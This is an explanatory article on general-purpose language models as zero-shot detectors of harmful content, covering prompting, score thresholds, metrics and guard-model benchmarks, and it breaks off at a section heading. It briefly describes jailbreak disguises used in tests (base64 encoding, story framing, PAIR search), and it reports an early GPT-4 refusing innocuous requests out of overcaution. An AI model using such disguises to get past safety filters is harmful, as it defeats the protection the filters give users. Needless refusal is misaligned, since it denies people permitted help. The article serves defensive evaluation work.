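# General-purpose language models as zero-shot detectors of harmful content

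## How a general-purpose model is used to detect harm

Chatbots, forums and video platforms receive far more text than people can read, and some of it is harmful, such as threats, hate speech, instructions for making weapons, and requests for such instructions. Operators have traditionally relied on human moderators to find it, supported by small machine-learning models that are each built for one kind of content. A developer can instead ask a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, in ordinary words whether a text is harmful, without first training it for the task.

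The text goes in together with an instruction, and often with a written policy that defines which content counts as a violation. A verdict comes out: "safe" or "unsafe", "yes" or "no", sometimes a letter that stands for a category. A general-purpose model in this role is a zero-shot detector: it labels content from instructions alone, with no labelled examples and no training for the task. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025), which applied the method to the titles of YouTube videos, expresses it as a function,

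$$f(x) = \mathcal{L}(x, P)$$

where $x$ is the text, $P$ the instruction and $\mathcal{L}$ the model. Almost everything a developer can adjust sits in $P$. If the developer rewrites one sentence of the policy, the detector works to the new rule from the next call on.

### Examples, training and fixed categories

"Zero-shot" means that the instruction contains no labelled examples. A few-shot instruction includes some. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used two to four examples per category, mixing unsafe texts with safe ones that are easy to mistake for unsafe. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they must be included in every call.

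A trained guard model differs from a prompted general-purpose model in that its weights have been fine-tuned to detect harm. Llama Guard began as Llama2-7b, a small general-purpose model from Meta. Meta's red team, staff who attack the company's own models, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the developers fine-tuned the model on three quarters of them. Google built *ShieldGemma* (2024) in much the same way from its Gemma 2 models. Inan and colleagues also call Llama Guard "zero-shot" when they give it an unfamiliar list of categories without examples, but it is still a trained guard model, whatever the instruction contains.

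Older moderation services don't let users supply their own policy. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide for developers, the model behind its free moderation service returns a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 fixed categories. The model learned these categories from labelled data, which included de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic examples, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A company that wants to stop its chatbot from recommending doses of medicine will find no category for that. With a zero-shot detector, it can write the rule itself, but then has to test how well the model applies it.

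### Judging the question and judging the answer

A detector can classify a user's request (prompt classification) or a model's response (output classification). Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo. The request is safe, but the response falls under criminal planning. They used the same model for both tasks and switched between them by changing the wording of the instruction.

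Prompts and outputs also need different rules. In *ShieldGemma*, a user's prompt breaks the policy if it contains harmful content or seeks to obtain it, including innocent-looking prompts meant to manoeuvre a chatbot into a harmful reply. An output breaks the policy only if it contains harmful content, judged with the user's prompt as context. Politeness is a poor indicator of safety in both prompts and outputs. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) scores the response rather than the prompt because a response can be polite and free of profanity and still give detailed instructions for illicit activity. According to OpenAI's guide, a refusal can also be wrongly flagged if it discusses the harmful content it declines to provide.

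### From instruction to verdict

Inan and colleagues break the instruction into four parts: the guidelines, the type of classification, the conversation to classify and the output format. A minimal version for a harmless question could read:

> Decide whether the user's question breaks the policy. Policy: a question breaks the policy if it asks for help in injuring a person or an animal. Questions about software do not break it, even when they contain violent words. Question: "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" Answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe".

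The model turns this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Here "safe" should have by far the highest probability, and the model returns it. A short program then strips spaces from the answer, converts it to lowercase, and compares it with the two permitted words. Because the answer matches "safe", the program passes the question on to the chatbot. If the answer had been "unsafe", the program would have blocked the question or sent it to a human reviewer.

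The model may also answer with neither word, so the developer has to decide in advance how to handle such answers. When Inan and colleagues tried the original Llama2-7b as a zero-shot detector, it gave only malformed answers, and they recorded its score as zero. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for its March 2023 model, describes a case in which GPT-4 received a policy on sexual content with three labels, N0, N1 and N2, but the question offered only N0 and N1. GPT-4 answered N2, which was correct under the policy. A parser that accepted only the two offered labels would have discarded the correct answer.

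Small changes to the prompt's form can matter as much as the policy. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, an early study of such detectors, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) removed the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from their template, and accuracy fell severely for almost all of their models. Swapping individual words in the template had little effect overall.

Some prompts require the model to give its verdict before any explanation. *ShieldGemma*'s instruction requires "Yes" or "No" first and a step-by-step argument afterwards, and OpenAI's graders for GPT-4 also had to begin with a letter. This order makes the output easy to parse, but the explanation cannot change the verdict, because a language model writes its output from left to right.

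### Scores and thresholds

A one-word verdict hides how close the decision was. The probabilities behind the word can supply a score. For the words "safe" and "unsafe" it is

$$s = \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose that for the question about the Python process, the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.90 and "unsafe" 0.06, with the remaining 0.04 spread over other words. The score is 0.06 / (0.90 + 0.06), or about 0.063. The developer sets a threshold and flags any input whose score reaches it. The question passes at a threshold of 0.5. A developer who wants to miss less harmful content might lower the threshold to 0.05, but the detector would then wrongly flag the question.

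Schick and colleagues used this ratio with "Yes" and "No". *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) asked Llama3-8B-instruct whether a sentence was toxic and counted the answer as positive whenever "yes" had the higher logit, the raw number from which the model computes a probability. That amounts to a threshold of 0.5. *ShieldGemma* has a more general formula:

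$$s = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

$LL$ is the log likelihood, the logarithm of the word's probability. Raising the temperature $T$ or the constant $\alpha$ pulls the score towards 0.5, so the detector looks less certain. *ShieldGemma* uses $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ in its experiments, which reduces the formula to the simple ratio.

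*SafeLLM* (2025) gives the model two options, "(A) Harmless" and "(B) Harmful", and averages the probability of B with an external classifier's score, using adjustable weights. *Prefix Probing* (2025) uses prefix probabilities from the model already in service, so the operator doesn't need to deploy a second one. When a policy has several categories, *ShieldGemma* scores each one and uses the highest score. A single high score is enough to flag the content, so each added category creates another chance of a false alarm.

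A score of 0.063 does not necessarily mean that 6.3% of such questions are harmful. Developers therefore usually choose the threshold by trying several values on labelled data, and Schick and colleagues set aside 2,000 examples for this. Strictly speaking, this uses labels in a method described as needing none, and a result obtained with a tuned threshold overstates the performance of a detector that will run without one. Model upgrades can also make a threshold outdated, and OpenAI warns users of its moderation service that they may then need to recalibrate rules built on the scores.

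Access to a model's token probabilities depends on the provider. In 2023, Inan and colleagues had no scores from GPT-4, so they could compare only its final labels with Llama Guard's. A year later, *ShieldGemma* calculated a score from the log probability of GPT-4's first token, available through OpenAI's API. Without such access, a developer cannot adjust a threshold and has to change the instruction to make the detector stricter or more lenient.

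### Measuring a detector

Every item that a detector labels falls into one of four groups. True positives ($TP$) are harmful items that it flags, and false negatives ($FN$) are harmful items that it misses. False positives ($FP$) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives ($TN$) are harmless items that it lets through. The usual measures follow from these counts:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

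$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are high.

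Precision and F1 depend on how common harm is in the data, and the effect is large. Take a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a service that receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The detector flags 950 of the harmful prompts. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Of 10,940 flags, 950 are right, a precision of about 8.7%. The same detector on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts looks almost perfect:

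| | Balanced test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Right flags | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 99.0% | 8.7% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

An F1 score from a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance on a live service unless the benchmark contains a similar proportion of harmful content. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time on the live traffic above.

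Whether a precision of 8.7% is tolerable depends on what happens to the flags. The detector is useful if they go to human reviewers, because it has cut a million prompts to about eleven thousand and kept 95% of the harmful ones. If each flag automatically blocks a user, the service turns away more than ten innocent people for every harmful request it stops. For half of its flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.095%, less than a tenth of the original rate.

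Some researchers fix the false-positive rate and report how much of the harmful content the detector finds within that limit. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) does this at rates of 1% and 3%, among others. Inan and colleagues preferred the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision and detection rate across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. AUPRC is convenient for comparing detectors before choosing a threshold, but it changes with the proportion of harmful content in the test set.

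### Why a model can do this without training for it

Researchers usually give three reasons why a general-purpose model can detect harm without being trained for the task: its pretraining text included descriptions and examples of harm, safety training gave it norms, and it can follow instructions. The evidence for these explanations is uneven.

Pretraining is the best-supported explanation for a model's ability to detect harm. Schick and colleagues tested models that had learned only to predict text, GPT-2 and a version of T5 without further task training, on sentences that GPT-2 had generated. They asked the models whether each sentence contained, for example, a threat or "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest reached an average accuracy of 72.7% over six attributes, and the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, reached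 87.3%. The larger models also worked reasonably well when the question mentioned "toxic language" without defining it, so some notion of toxicity must have come from pretraining.

That experiment made the task easier by leaving out much of the ambiguous material. For each attribute, the researchers used only the 10,000 sentences most likely to show it and the 10,000 least likely. The labels came from Perspective API, Google's automatic toxicity classifier, whose toxicity scores have a correlation of only 0.65 with human judgements. The attributes were also mostly matters of tone, which can be recognised from the words themselves. The experiment did not test whether the models have the knowledge to recognise that a polite chemistry question leads towards a weapon.

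Researchers can only conjecture which pretraining texts give models the ability to detect harm. *OPT* (2022), the paper on Meta's open model OPT-175B, reports that the model produced more toxic text than two comparable models. Its developers "suspect" that unmoderated social media posts in the training data made it better at both generating and detecting toxic language. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* reports that its researchers "expect" models to have an inherent understanding of harm because they have seen so much data. Neither statement is based on an experiment that removed such texts from the training data and measured the effect on detection.

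There is some direct evidence that instruction following matters. Llama2-7b's malformed answers show that a model may contain a good deal of information about harm and still be useless as a detector if it cannot keep to a format. Llama Guard, a fine-tuned version of Llama2-7b, scored an AUPRC of 0.626 on the same test, but fine-tuning had taught it both the format and the labels, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Inan and colleagues also showed that the text of the policy affects performance. On OpenAI's moderation test set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the instruction, and 0.872 with descriptions and examples added. These gains are modest, and they may differ in a general-purpose model because Llama Guard was trained as a guard model.

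The contribution of safety training to harm detection is mostly inferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback and told its contractors to reward refusals of certain classes of request. This teaches a model how to respond, and plausibly also helps it label other people's text, though Schick and colleagues obtained useful labels from models that had never undergone such training. Safety training might even make detection worse. OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4 had become too cautious and refused innocuous requests, and a similarly cautious detector would flag harmless requests that share only surface features with harmful ones. The effect of safety training matters less for detectors that have a detailed written policy, because the policy can supply some of the norms directly.

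### The 2023 proposal and the arrival of reasoning models

Before GPT-4, OpenAI had used specialised moderation classifiers derived from its GPT models, with set categories, which it announced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). With GPT-4, it began to use the general model itself, first in GPT-4's own training. The grader, described in the system card as "simply a zero-shot GPT-4 classifier", received a response, optionally the prompt, and a human-written rubric. It returned a letter that classified the response, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as disallowed content. OpenAI then rewarded the model under training according to the letter.

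The system card also describes how GPT-4 helped build ordinary moderation classifiers. Given a few examples, it labelled training data. It also labelled test sets according to a draft policy, and its mistakes exposed gaps in the draft. OpenAI turned this into a public proposal in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023). Policy experts write a guideline and label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 labels the same examples using the guideline, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguity in the guideline, and rewrite it. They repeat the comparison until they are satisfied with the policy. For large volumes of content, they can use GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller guard model.

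According to OpenAI, the loop cuts the development of a policy from months to hours. Its main merit is that a disagreement between the experts and GPT-4 can be evidence of a fault in the policy, not only in the model. A weakness is that the experts keep revising the guideline until GPT-4 agrees with them on a small set of examples, so they need fresh examples to find out whether the agreement extends any further. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators and worse than experienced ones. OpenAI's proposal warned of biases from training and kept people in the process for difficult cases.

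OpenAI was already exploring whether GPT-4 would label more accurately if it reasoned step by step. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced o3, a reasoning model trained through reinforcement learning to produce what the *o3 and o4 mini system card* calls "a long internal chain of thought" before it answers. OpenAI says that o3 can use this chain to reason about the company's safety policies when a prompt may be unsafe. When a detector reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning can affect that verdict. However, *Reasoning's Razor* reports that reasoning can raise accuracy and still lower the detection rate when the limit on false positives is strict.

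## Comparisons with trained guard models on openly harmful content

The purpose of openly harmful content is visible in its wording, as in a plain request for a bomb recipe, so it should be easy for any detector to catch. Published comparisons differ on whether trained guard models or prompted general-purpose models detect it better, and much of the disagreement comes from which products and test texts the researchers chose.

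### GPT-4 as a baseline

Developers of early guard models, including Llama Guard's, used GPT-4 as a yardstick. In 2024, Google's developers measured *ShieldGemma* against a June 2023 version of it. They reported F1 scores on four test sets:

| Test set | ShieldGemma 9B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own prompts | 0.828 | 0.810 |
| Google's own responses | 0.753 | 0.713 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.821 | 0.705 |
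| ToxicChat (real prompts to a public chatbot) | 0.694 | 0.683 |

The guard model outscored GPT-4 on all four test sets. Google reports an average lead of 6.4% in relative terms, or about 4.6 points. Most of that lead comes from OpenAI's moderation set. On ToxicChat the lead is about one point, and GPT-4 did better there than the first Llama Guard, which scored 0.616. For the two external sets, Google took the baseline scores from earlier papers, so GPT-4 may have been given different instructions.

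A larger problem, which the developers acknowledge, is that ShieldGemma had been trained on texts like those in the test, while GPT-4 had only the instruction. The developers drew 15,000 examples from one pool of mostly synthetic text, all labelled under the same policy, then trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 and tested on the other 4,500. They call the gap "expected" and the comparison less favourable to GPT-4 in their breakdown by type of harm, where ShieldGemma's lead was widest.

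That breakdown also shows that GPT-4 classified 76% of the hate speech as harassment too, a weakness not visible in the overall scores. This is a problem only for a service that handles the two differently. Some of the confusion may come from the policy, because an abusive message about one person's religion fits both of Google's definitions.

### BELLS and the "bitter lesson"

A fairer test needs texts that neither side has trained on, and preferably someone other than a vendor to run it. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), who work with the French AI safety centre CeSIA, set out to provide one in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. They ran their tests in January and February 2025. Their benchmark, BELLS, sorts prompts by harmfulness (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether they ask directly or use a jailbreak.

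The direct part has 990 prompts in 11 categories of harm, divided equally among the three levels, so 330 are harmful. The researchers turned these into more than 5,000 disguised variants in three families. The first family changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it in base64. The second puts the request in a story, and the third comes from PAIR, an automated method that searches for a working jailbreak.

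The researchers compared five products sold or published as safeguards (Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, Meta's Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo) with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and DeepSeek. They also ran Llama Guard 4, but only on direct prompts. The general-purpose models received the instruction "Classify the following prompt as harmful or benign," and none of them used a reasoning mode.

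The BELLS score gives a quarter of its weight to the detection rate on direct harmful prompts, a quarter to the detection rate on disguised ones, and half to the false-positive rate on direct benign prompts. If the last part counts as the share of benign prompts that the detector lets through, the score is

$$S = 0.25\,D_{\text{direct}} + 0.25\,D_{\text{disguised}} + 0.5\,(1 - FPR)$$

A program that flags everything, or nothing, gets a BELLS score of 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than ignoring the input. The score leaves out borderline prompts and harmless requests in jailbreak templates. Leaving out the harmless requests helped some of the products, because Mariaccia and colleagues found that they flagged every question in a jailbreak template, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe.

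The general-purpose models still did better. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard detected 0% of the direct prompts in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Llama Guard 4 did worse on direct prompts than every prompted general-purpose model. NeMo, the best of the products on these prompts, is itself a prompted general-purpose model. The researchers ran it with its default instruction and GPT-3.5 Turbo. No system detected more than 80% in every category.

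In a smaller experiment, the researchers let GPT-4o, Grok-2 and a Gemini model vote on 100 prompts, some harmful and some benign. The best single model had a detection rate of 90%, and the vote raised this to 94%, with a false-positive rate that only GPT-4o beat. If half of the prompts were harmful, the gain amounts to two prompts, and the researchers call the result preliminary. Voting helps only as far as the models make different mistakes. Three detectors that each catch 90% of harmful prompts, with independent errors, would together catch

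$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

by majority. The observed 94% is lower, either because the weaker two models fell short of 90% or because the three tended to miss the same prompts.

Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting a wide range of misuse requires the general capabilities of large language models. They call this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, after the observation in AI research that general methods that use more computation tend to beat specialised ones.

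The results are limited evidence about trained guard models in general, because the sample of five products is small, as the researchers acknowledge, and some of the products were not built for this task. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in jailbreaks and prompt injections (text that tries to take over a model's instructions). A plain question about bombs contains neither, so a score of 0% is little evidence of how well a model trained to recognise harmful subjects would do. The researchers reply that a filter in real use must handle every kind of threat. That is a good reason not to rely on Prompt Guard alone, but it doesn't show that specialised training is the weaker method.

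### BELLS-O: harmful requests

A year later, the same centre published a successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), with one researcher in common. It tests 33 detectors from 17 developers and evaluates content moderation and jailbreak detection separately. Dedicated jailbreak detectors are tested only on jailbreaks and prompt injections, except for Lakera Guard, which is also built for content moderation. The products that had scored near zero on direct questions therefore don't appear in the content-moderation ranking.

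The input set contains 1,400 prompts, with 100 in each of 11 harm categories and 300 benign ones. For most categories, the researchers wrote 30 prompts by hand, took 40 from published safety datasets and generated 30 with an uncensored model. Two researchers approved every prompt and left out borderline cases. Every general-purpose model received the same short instruction to answer 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is benign, without a definition of harm. Guard models received the prompts in their native format. The researchers set reasoning to the lowest level in models where it was adjustable.

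They ran nearly every detector five times, and the results hardly varied between runs. The table gives a selection, in percent:

| Detector | Type | Inputs: detection rate | Inputs: false-positive rate | Outputs: detection rate | Outputs: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | trained guard model | 94.9 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | general-purpose | 93.5 | 0.3 | 94.6 | 0.2 |
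| Ministral 3B | general-purpose | 92.9 | 1.7 | 96.1 | 6.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | trained guard model | 92.9 | 0.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | general-purpose | 92.1 | 0.9 | 93.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | general-purpose | 89.5 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | trained guard model | 74.1 | 2.3 | 69.9 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general-purpose | 74.0 | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | trained guard model | 70.4 | 2.0 | 82.3 | 2.7 |
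| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general-purpose | 64.6 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 0.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | trained guard model | 18.3 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |

Both types appear near the top and near the bottom, and the spread within each type is far larger than the gap between the best of each. On inputs, a guard model from the Qwen team leads gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general-purpose model from OpenAI, by 1.4 points. Waibl and colleagues checked this lead prompt by prompt. Of the 1,100 harmful inputs, Qwen3Guard caught 40 that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 that Qwen3Guard missed. McNemar's test uses only these disagreements:

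$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|40 - 23| - 1)^2}{40 + 23} = \frac{256}{63} \approx 4.06$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044. Because the researchers compared ten pairs of detectors, they required a value below 0.005, so Qwen3Guard's lead is not statistically significant. Nor is any other difference between a guard model and a general-purpose model in the top groups, on inputs or on outputs. Qwen3Guard's lead could still be real. Its 95% interval, before correction for multiple comparisons, runs from 0.1 to 3.0 points in Qwen3Guard's favour.

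The disagreements also suggest that the two types of detector could be useful together. A service that flagged every prompt flagged by either detector would have caught about 97% of the harmful inputs, since gpt-oss-120b catches 23 of the 56 that Qwen3Guard misses. The false-positive rate on this test set would have stayed at about 0.3%.

Qwen3Guard can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and its first place depends on strict mode, which counts "controversial" as harmful. In loose mode, which counts "controversial" as harmless, the model's detection rate on inputs falls to 82.3%, below GPT-5.2's. Strict mode causes no extra false alarms on BELLS-O because the benign prompts are unambiguously benign. On a live service, many prompts labelled "controversial" would be harmless, and BELLS-O does not measure how many.

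The false-positive rates of zero are also uncertain. A detector that wrongly flags none of 300 benign prompts could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. On the million-prompt service from the earlier example, that would mean about 13,000 wrong flags.

Changing the instruction shifted the results of individual models by more than the gap between general-purpose and guard models. Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on four general-purpose models: the short one, a longer policy-style one, and the policy-style one with the 11 categories added. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% with the short instruction to 84.5% with either longer one. GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% with the short instruction to 86.1% with the policy-style one and 89.8% with the categories added. The ranking uses the short instruction for every model, so it understates the accuracy Claude can reach.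 The researchers suspect that longer instructions lead some models to invent exceptions, but they did not test this.

A missed prompt can also reflect a disagreement about what counts as harmful. One prompt in the sexual-content category asks how to avoid recognition at a group sex event. The researchers count it as harmful, but a general-purpose model given no policy could reasonably call it harmless. Qwen3Guard flagged every prompt in this category, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 82%. The hardest category covers plagiarism, spam and academic dishonesty, with an average detection rate of 65.7% across all detectors, and operators differ on whether to block such requests. Disagreement over definitions is a less convincing explanation for the missed self-harm prompts. GPT-5.2 missed a third of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more than 60%.

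### Harmful answers

For output classification, Waibl and colleagues paired the prompts with responses. They left out hate speech because a model's answer to a hateful statement tends to add nothing new. This gave 1,300 pairs, 1,000 of them harmful. An uncensored model, instructed to be as harmful as possible for the harmful pairs, wrote the responses, and a second model rephrased them.

The general-purpose models did much better here than on requests. Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate rose from 64.6% to 92.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.0% to 91.3%, and GPT-5.2's from 89.5% to 95.4%. The stronger guard models' rates changed little. Part of GPT-5.2's gain comes from the absence of hate speech, since it had detected only 64.4% of the requests in that category. Without them, its rate on requests would have been about 92.0%. The missing category explains almost none of Haiku's gain.

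A more likely reason is that an answer contains evidence that a question lacks. Someone who asks how much cold medicine would keep them from waking up could be suicidal or just have worded a worry badly. An answer that lists doses well above the recommended amount is dangerous whatever the user meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 38.2% of the self-harm prompts and 89.0% of the self-harm answers. Checking answers may therefore be more reliable than checking questions for an operator who prefers a general-purpose model with a short instruction.

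The responses in BELLS-O are probably easier to classify than those of an ordinary chatbot. The generator had instructions to be harmful, and the rephrasing removed some of its remaining hedges. A commercial model that partly complies with a harmful request might instead mix warnings with usable detail. Quality control was also less thorough than for the inputs, with one researcher reading 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs and all the benign ones. The set contains only finished answers, so detection rates may not apply to a reasoning model's intermediate steps, which can contain harmful detail that the final answer omits.

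### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

In 2025 the general-purpose models clearly beat the guard products, but in 2026 the best guard models matched the general-purpose ones. The main change was which guard models were tested. Many of those tested in 2025 were jailbreak detectors, which were built for a different task. The 2026 ranking includes several models trained to classify harmful content across many categories, such as Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian.

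Both studies tested Llama Guard 4, and its results support this explanation. In the 2025 study, it scored below every general-purpose model on direct prompts. In the 2026 study, it still scored below most general-purpose models on inputs, but it was also more than 20 points behind Granite Guardian, another guard model. The 2025 study had measured a real weakness in Llama Guard 4 and attributed it to guard models in general.

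The scoring also changed. BELLS combined direct and disguised prompts in one score, so a weakness on either lowered it. BELLS-O reports them separately, and general-purpose models still have an advantage on disguised requests. None of the general-purpose models named in the 2025 ranking reappears in 2026, so the two studies can't show whether general-purpose models have improved. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the bitter lesson "is not that obvious" because a small specialised model can reach the same detection rate on a task with a stable list of categories.

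About four in ten of the harmful prompts come from published safety datasets, which guard-model developers may have used for training, and this could have raised guard models' scores. On the 300 prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, which allow a cleaner comparison, Qwen3Guard detected 91.0%, Ministral 3B 89.7%, gpt-oss-120b 88.9%, Granite Guardian 87.0% and GPT-5.2 81.8%. Almost all detectors, including the general-purpose ones, did worse on these prompts than on the published ones, and guard models and general-purpose models were still mixed near the top. Prior exposure therefore doesn't seem to explain why the best guard models do so well.

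The harm categories a guard model covers may explain more about the results of weaker models. ShieldGemma beat GPT-4 on its developers' data, but its 2B version detected only 18.3% of the inputs in BELLS-O. It found 58% of the CBRN prompts and 52% of those about physical harm, but none about hacking or privacy, which its developers had not made separate categories. However, it also found only 3% of the hate speech, which is one of the four harms it was mainly built to detect.

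### Missing verdicts

A prompted model does not always return a verdict. It may refuse to discuss the text, run out of tokens or answer in the wrong format, as Llama2-7b did in tests by Inan and colleagues. The researcher must then count the item as a miss, count it as a flag or drop it. Mariaccia and colleagues removed the Llama general-purpose models from BELLS because those models failed to answer more than half of the time. Removing them makes general-purpose models as a group look more dependable than they are.

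BELLS-O drops items without a readable verdict. This matters most for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b, which returned a verdict on only 1,124 of the 1,400 inputs on average. Its published detection rate is 61.9%. If all 276 missing verdicts concerned harmful prompts, the rate would be about 46% with missing verdicts counted as misses and about 71% with them counted as flags. A missing verdict should count as a flag if the operator's program blocks messages that receive no verdict, and as a miss if it lets them through.

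Google and Anthropic run their own filters around their models. Waibl and colleagues count a request blocked by such a filter as a harmful verdict, but treat refusals written by the model differently. When they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 inputs on harm to minors, Google's filter blocked about 42. These blocked inputs add almost four points to Gemini's detection rate of 92.1%, although the model never classified them. Counting blocks as verdicts can also raise a model's false-positive rate. On harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a false-positive rate of 14.4% with Anthropic's blocks counted and 3.5% without them.

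The code that converts a model's answers into labels can also affect the ranking. ThinkGuard, another trained guard model, scored 9.0 points higher on inputs than in a run about six months earlier, mainly because the researchers had changed this conversion. That gain is more than six times the gap between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b.

### Test texts written by a relative of the detector

In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral AI, won by a wide margin with a score of about 97%. An uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, so the researchers suspected a fingerprint, a statistical regularity in one model's writing that related models can detect.

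The researchers trained another model to rewrite Mistral's text in a more human style. They had the Mistral model paraphrase about 7,000 prompts written by people, then trained the rewriter to recover the originals. When they applied it to the 380 synthetic harmful prompts, Ministral's overall score fell three points to about 94%, which means it missed roughly 33 more prompts, or about 9% of those rewritten. No other detector's score changed much, so the rewriting had probably not just made the prompts harder to recognise as harmful.

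On the final input set, most detectors still catch slightly more of the synthetic prompts than of the others. The median gap is 2.8 points, and the Mistral models' gaps are not unusual. The largest gaps are for Claude Haiku 4.5 (19.6 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (12.2 points). Haiku wrote none of the synthetic prompts but helped select them from a larger pool, and Waibl and colleagues cannot rule out that it favoured ones that Claude models detect easily.

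The output set is more exposed to this problem because the Mistral model wrote every response, harmful and harmless, so there are no human-written ones for comparison. The researchers assume that paraphrasing worked there too. Ministral 3B has the highest detection rate on outputs, 96.1%, but it also flags 6.9% of the harmless responses, against 0.3% or less for the other four detectors in the top group. It may be reacting to who wrote the responses rather than to their content, or it may be oversensitive because it is a small model. The study does not separate the two explanations.

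An exploratory experiment in the same paper suggests that such traces can be subtle. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise atomic weapons and then write an unrelated story about a boy on a bicycle. They showed a fresh copy of the model this story and one written without the weapons summary, and asked which seemed more threatening. It picked the story written after the summary in all ten scenarios, regardless of the order in which the stories appeared, though both read as harmless. When the summary was about bananas instead of a dangerous subject, its choices were no better than chance. The effect was weaker in Sonnet 4.6 and unreliable across model families. It is therefore a reason to avoid using related models to generate and detect content, but it does not show how much doing so distorts other benchmarks.

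### Tests with a vendor's involvement

Many of the comparisons are run by companies that sell or publish guard models. Google, for example, ran its own tests of ShieldGemma. Waibl and colleagues point out that the AI Guardrails Index comes from a vendor whose own products lead most of its categories. A vendor can get such a result without falsifying anything, by choosing a test set that matches its training data or writing a weak instruction for the general-purpose baseline. BELLS-O comes from researchers who sell no guard model and whose work is supported by a grant from the UK AI Security Institute.

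Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* lies between the two. The company, which tests AI models, produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA and included several of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard models. It describes the analysis as independent and publishes the instructions it gave the models. It tested each model on 7,232 prompts from the public datasets WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. XSTest has 450 prompts, including harmless questions with alarming words. The comparison did not test the models on responses.

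The headline figure is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets, so one prompt in XSTest has about eleven times the weight of one in ToxicChat. F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts, which ranges from about 7% in ToxicChat to 44% in XSTest. One of the guard models, WildGuard, comes from the same institute as WildGuardTest, which could give it the kind of advantage that ShieldGemma had on Google's data.

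The comparison offers limited evidence on zero-shot detectors. Its only general-purpose models are the two sizes of gpt-oss, and Artificial Analysis calls their results exploratory. These models received a brief instruction to return a label, a category and a score. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI built to apply a written policy, received a full policy with definitions, exceptions and six worked examples. If they score higher than plain gpt-oss, the difference could come from the longer instruction as well as the training. Giving plain gpt-oss the same policy would separate the two effects.

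## Tests on disguised harm

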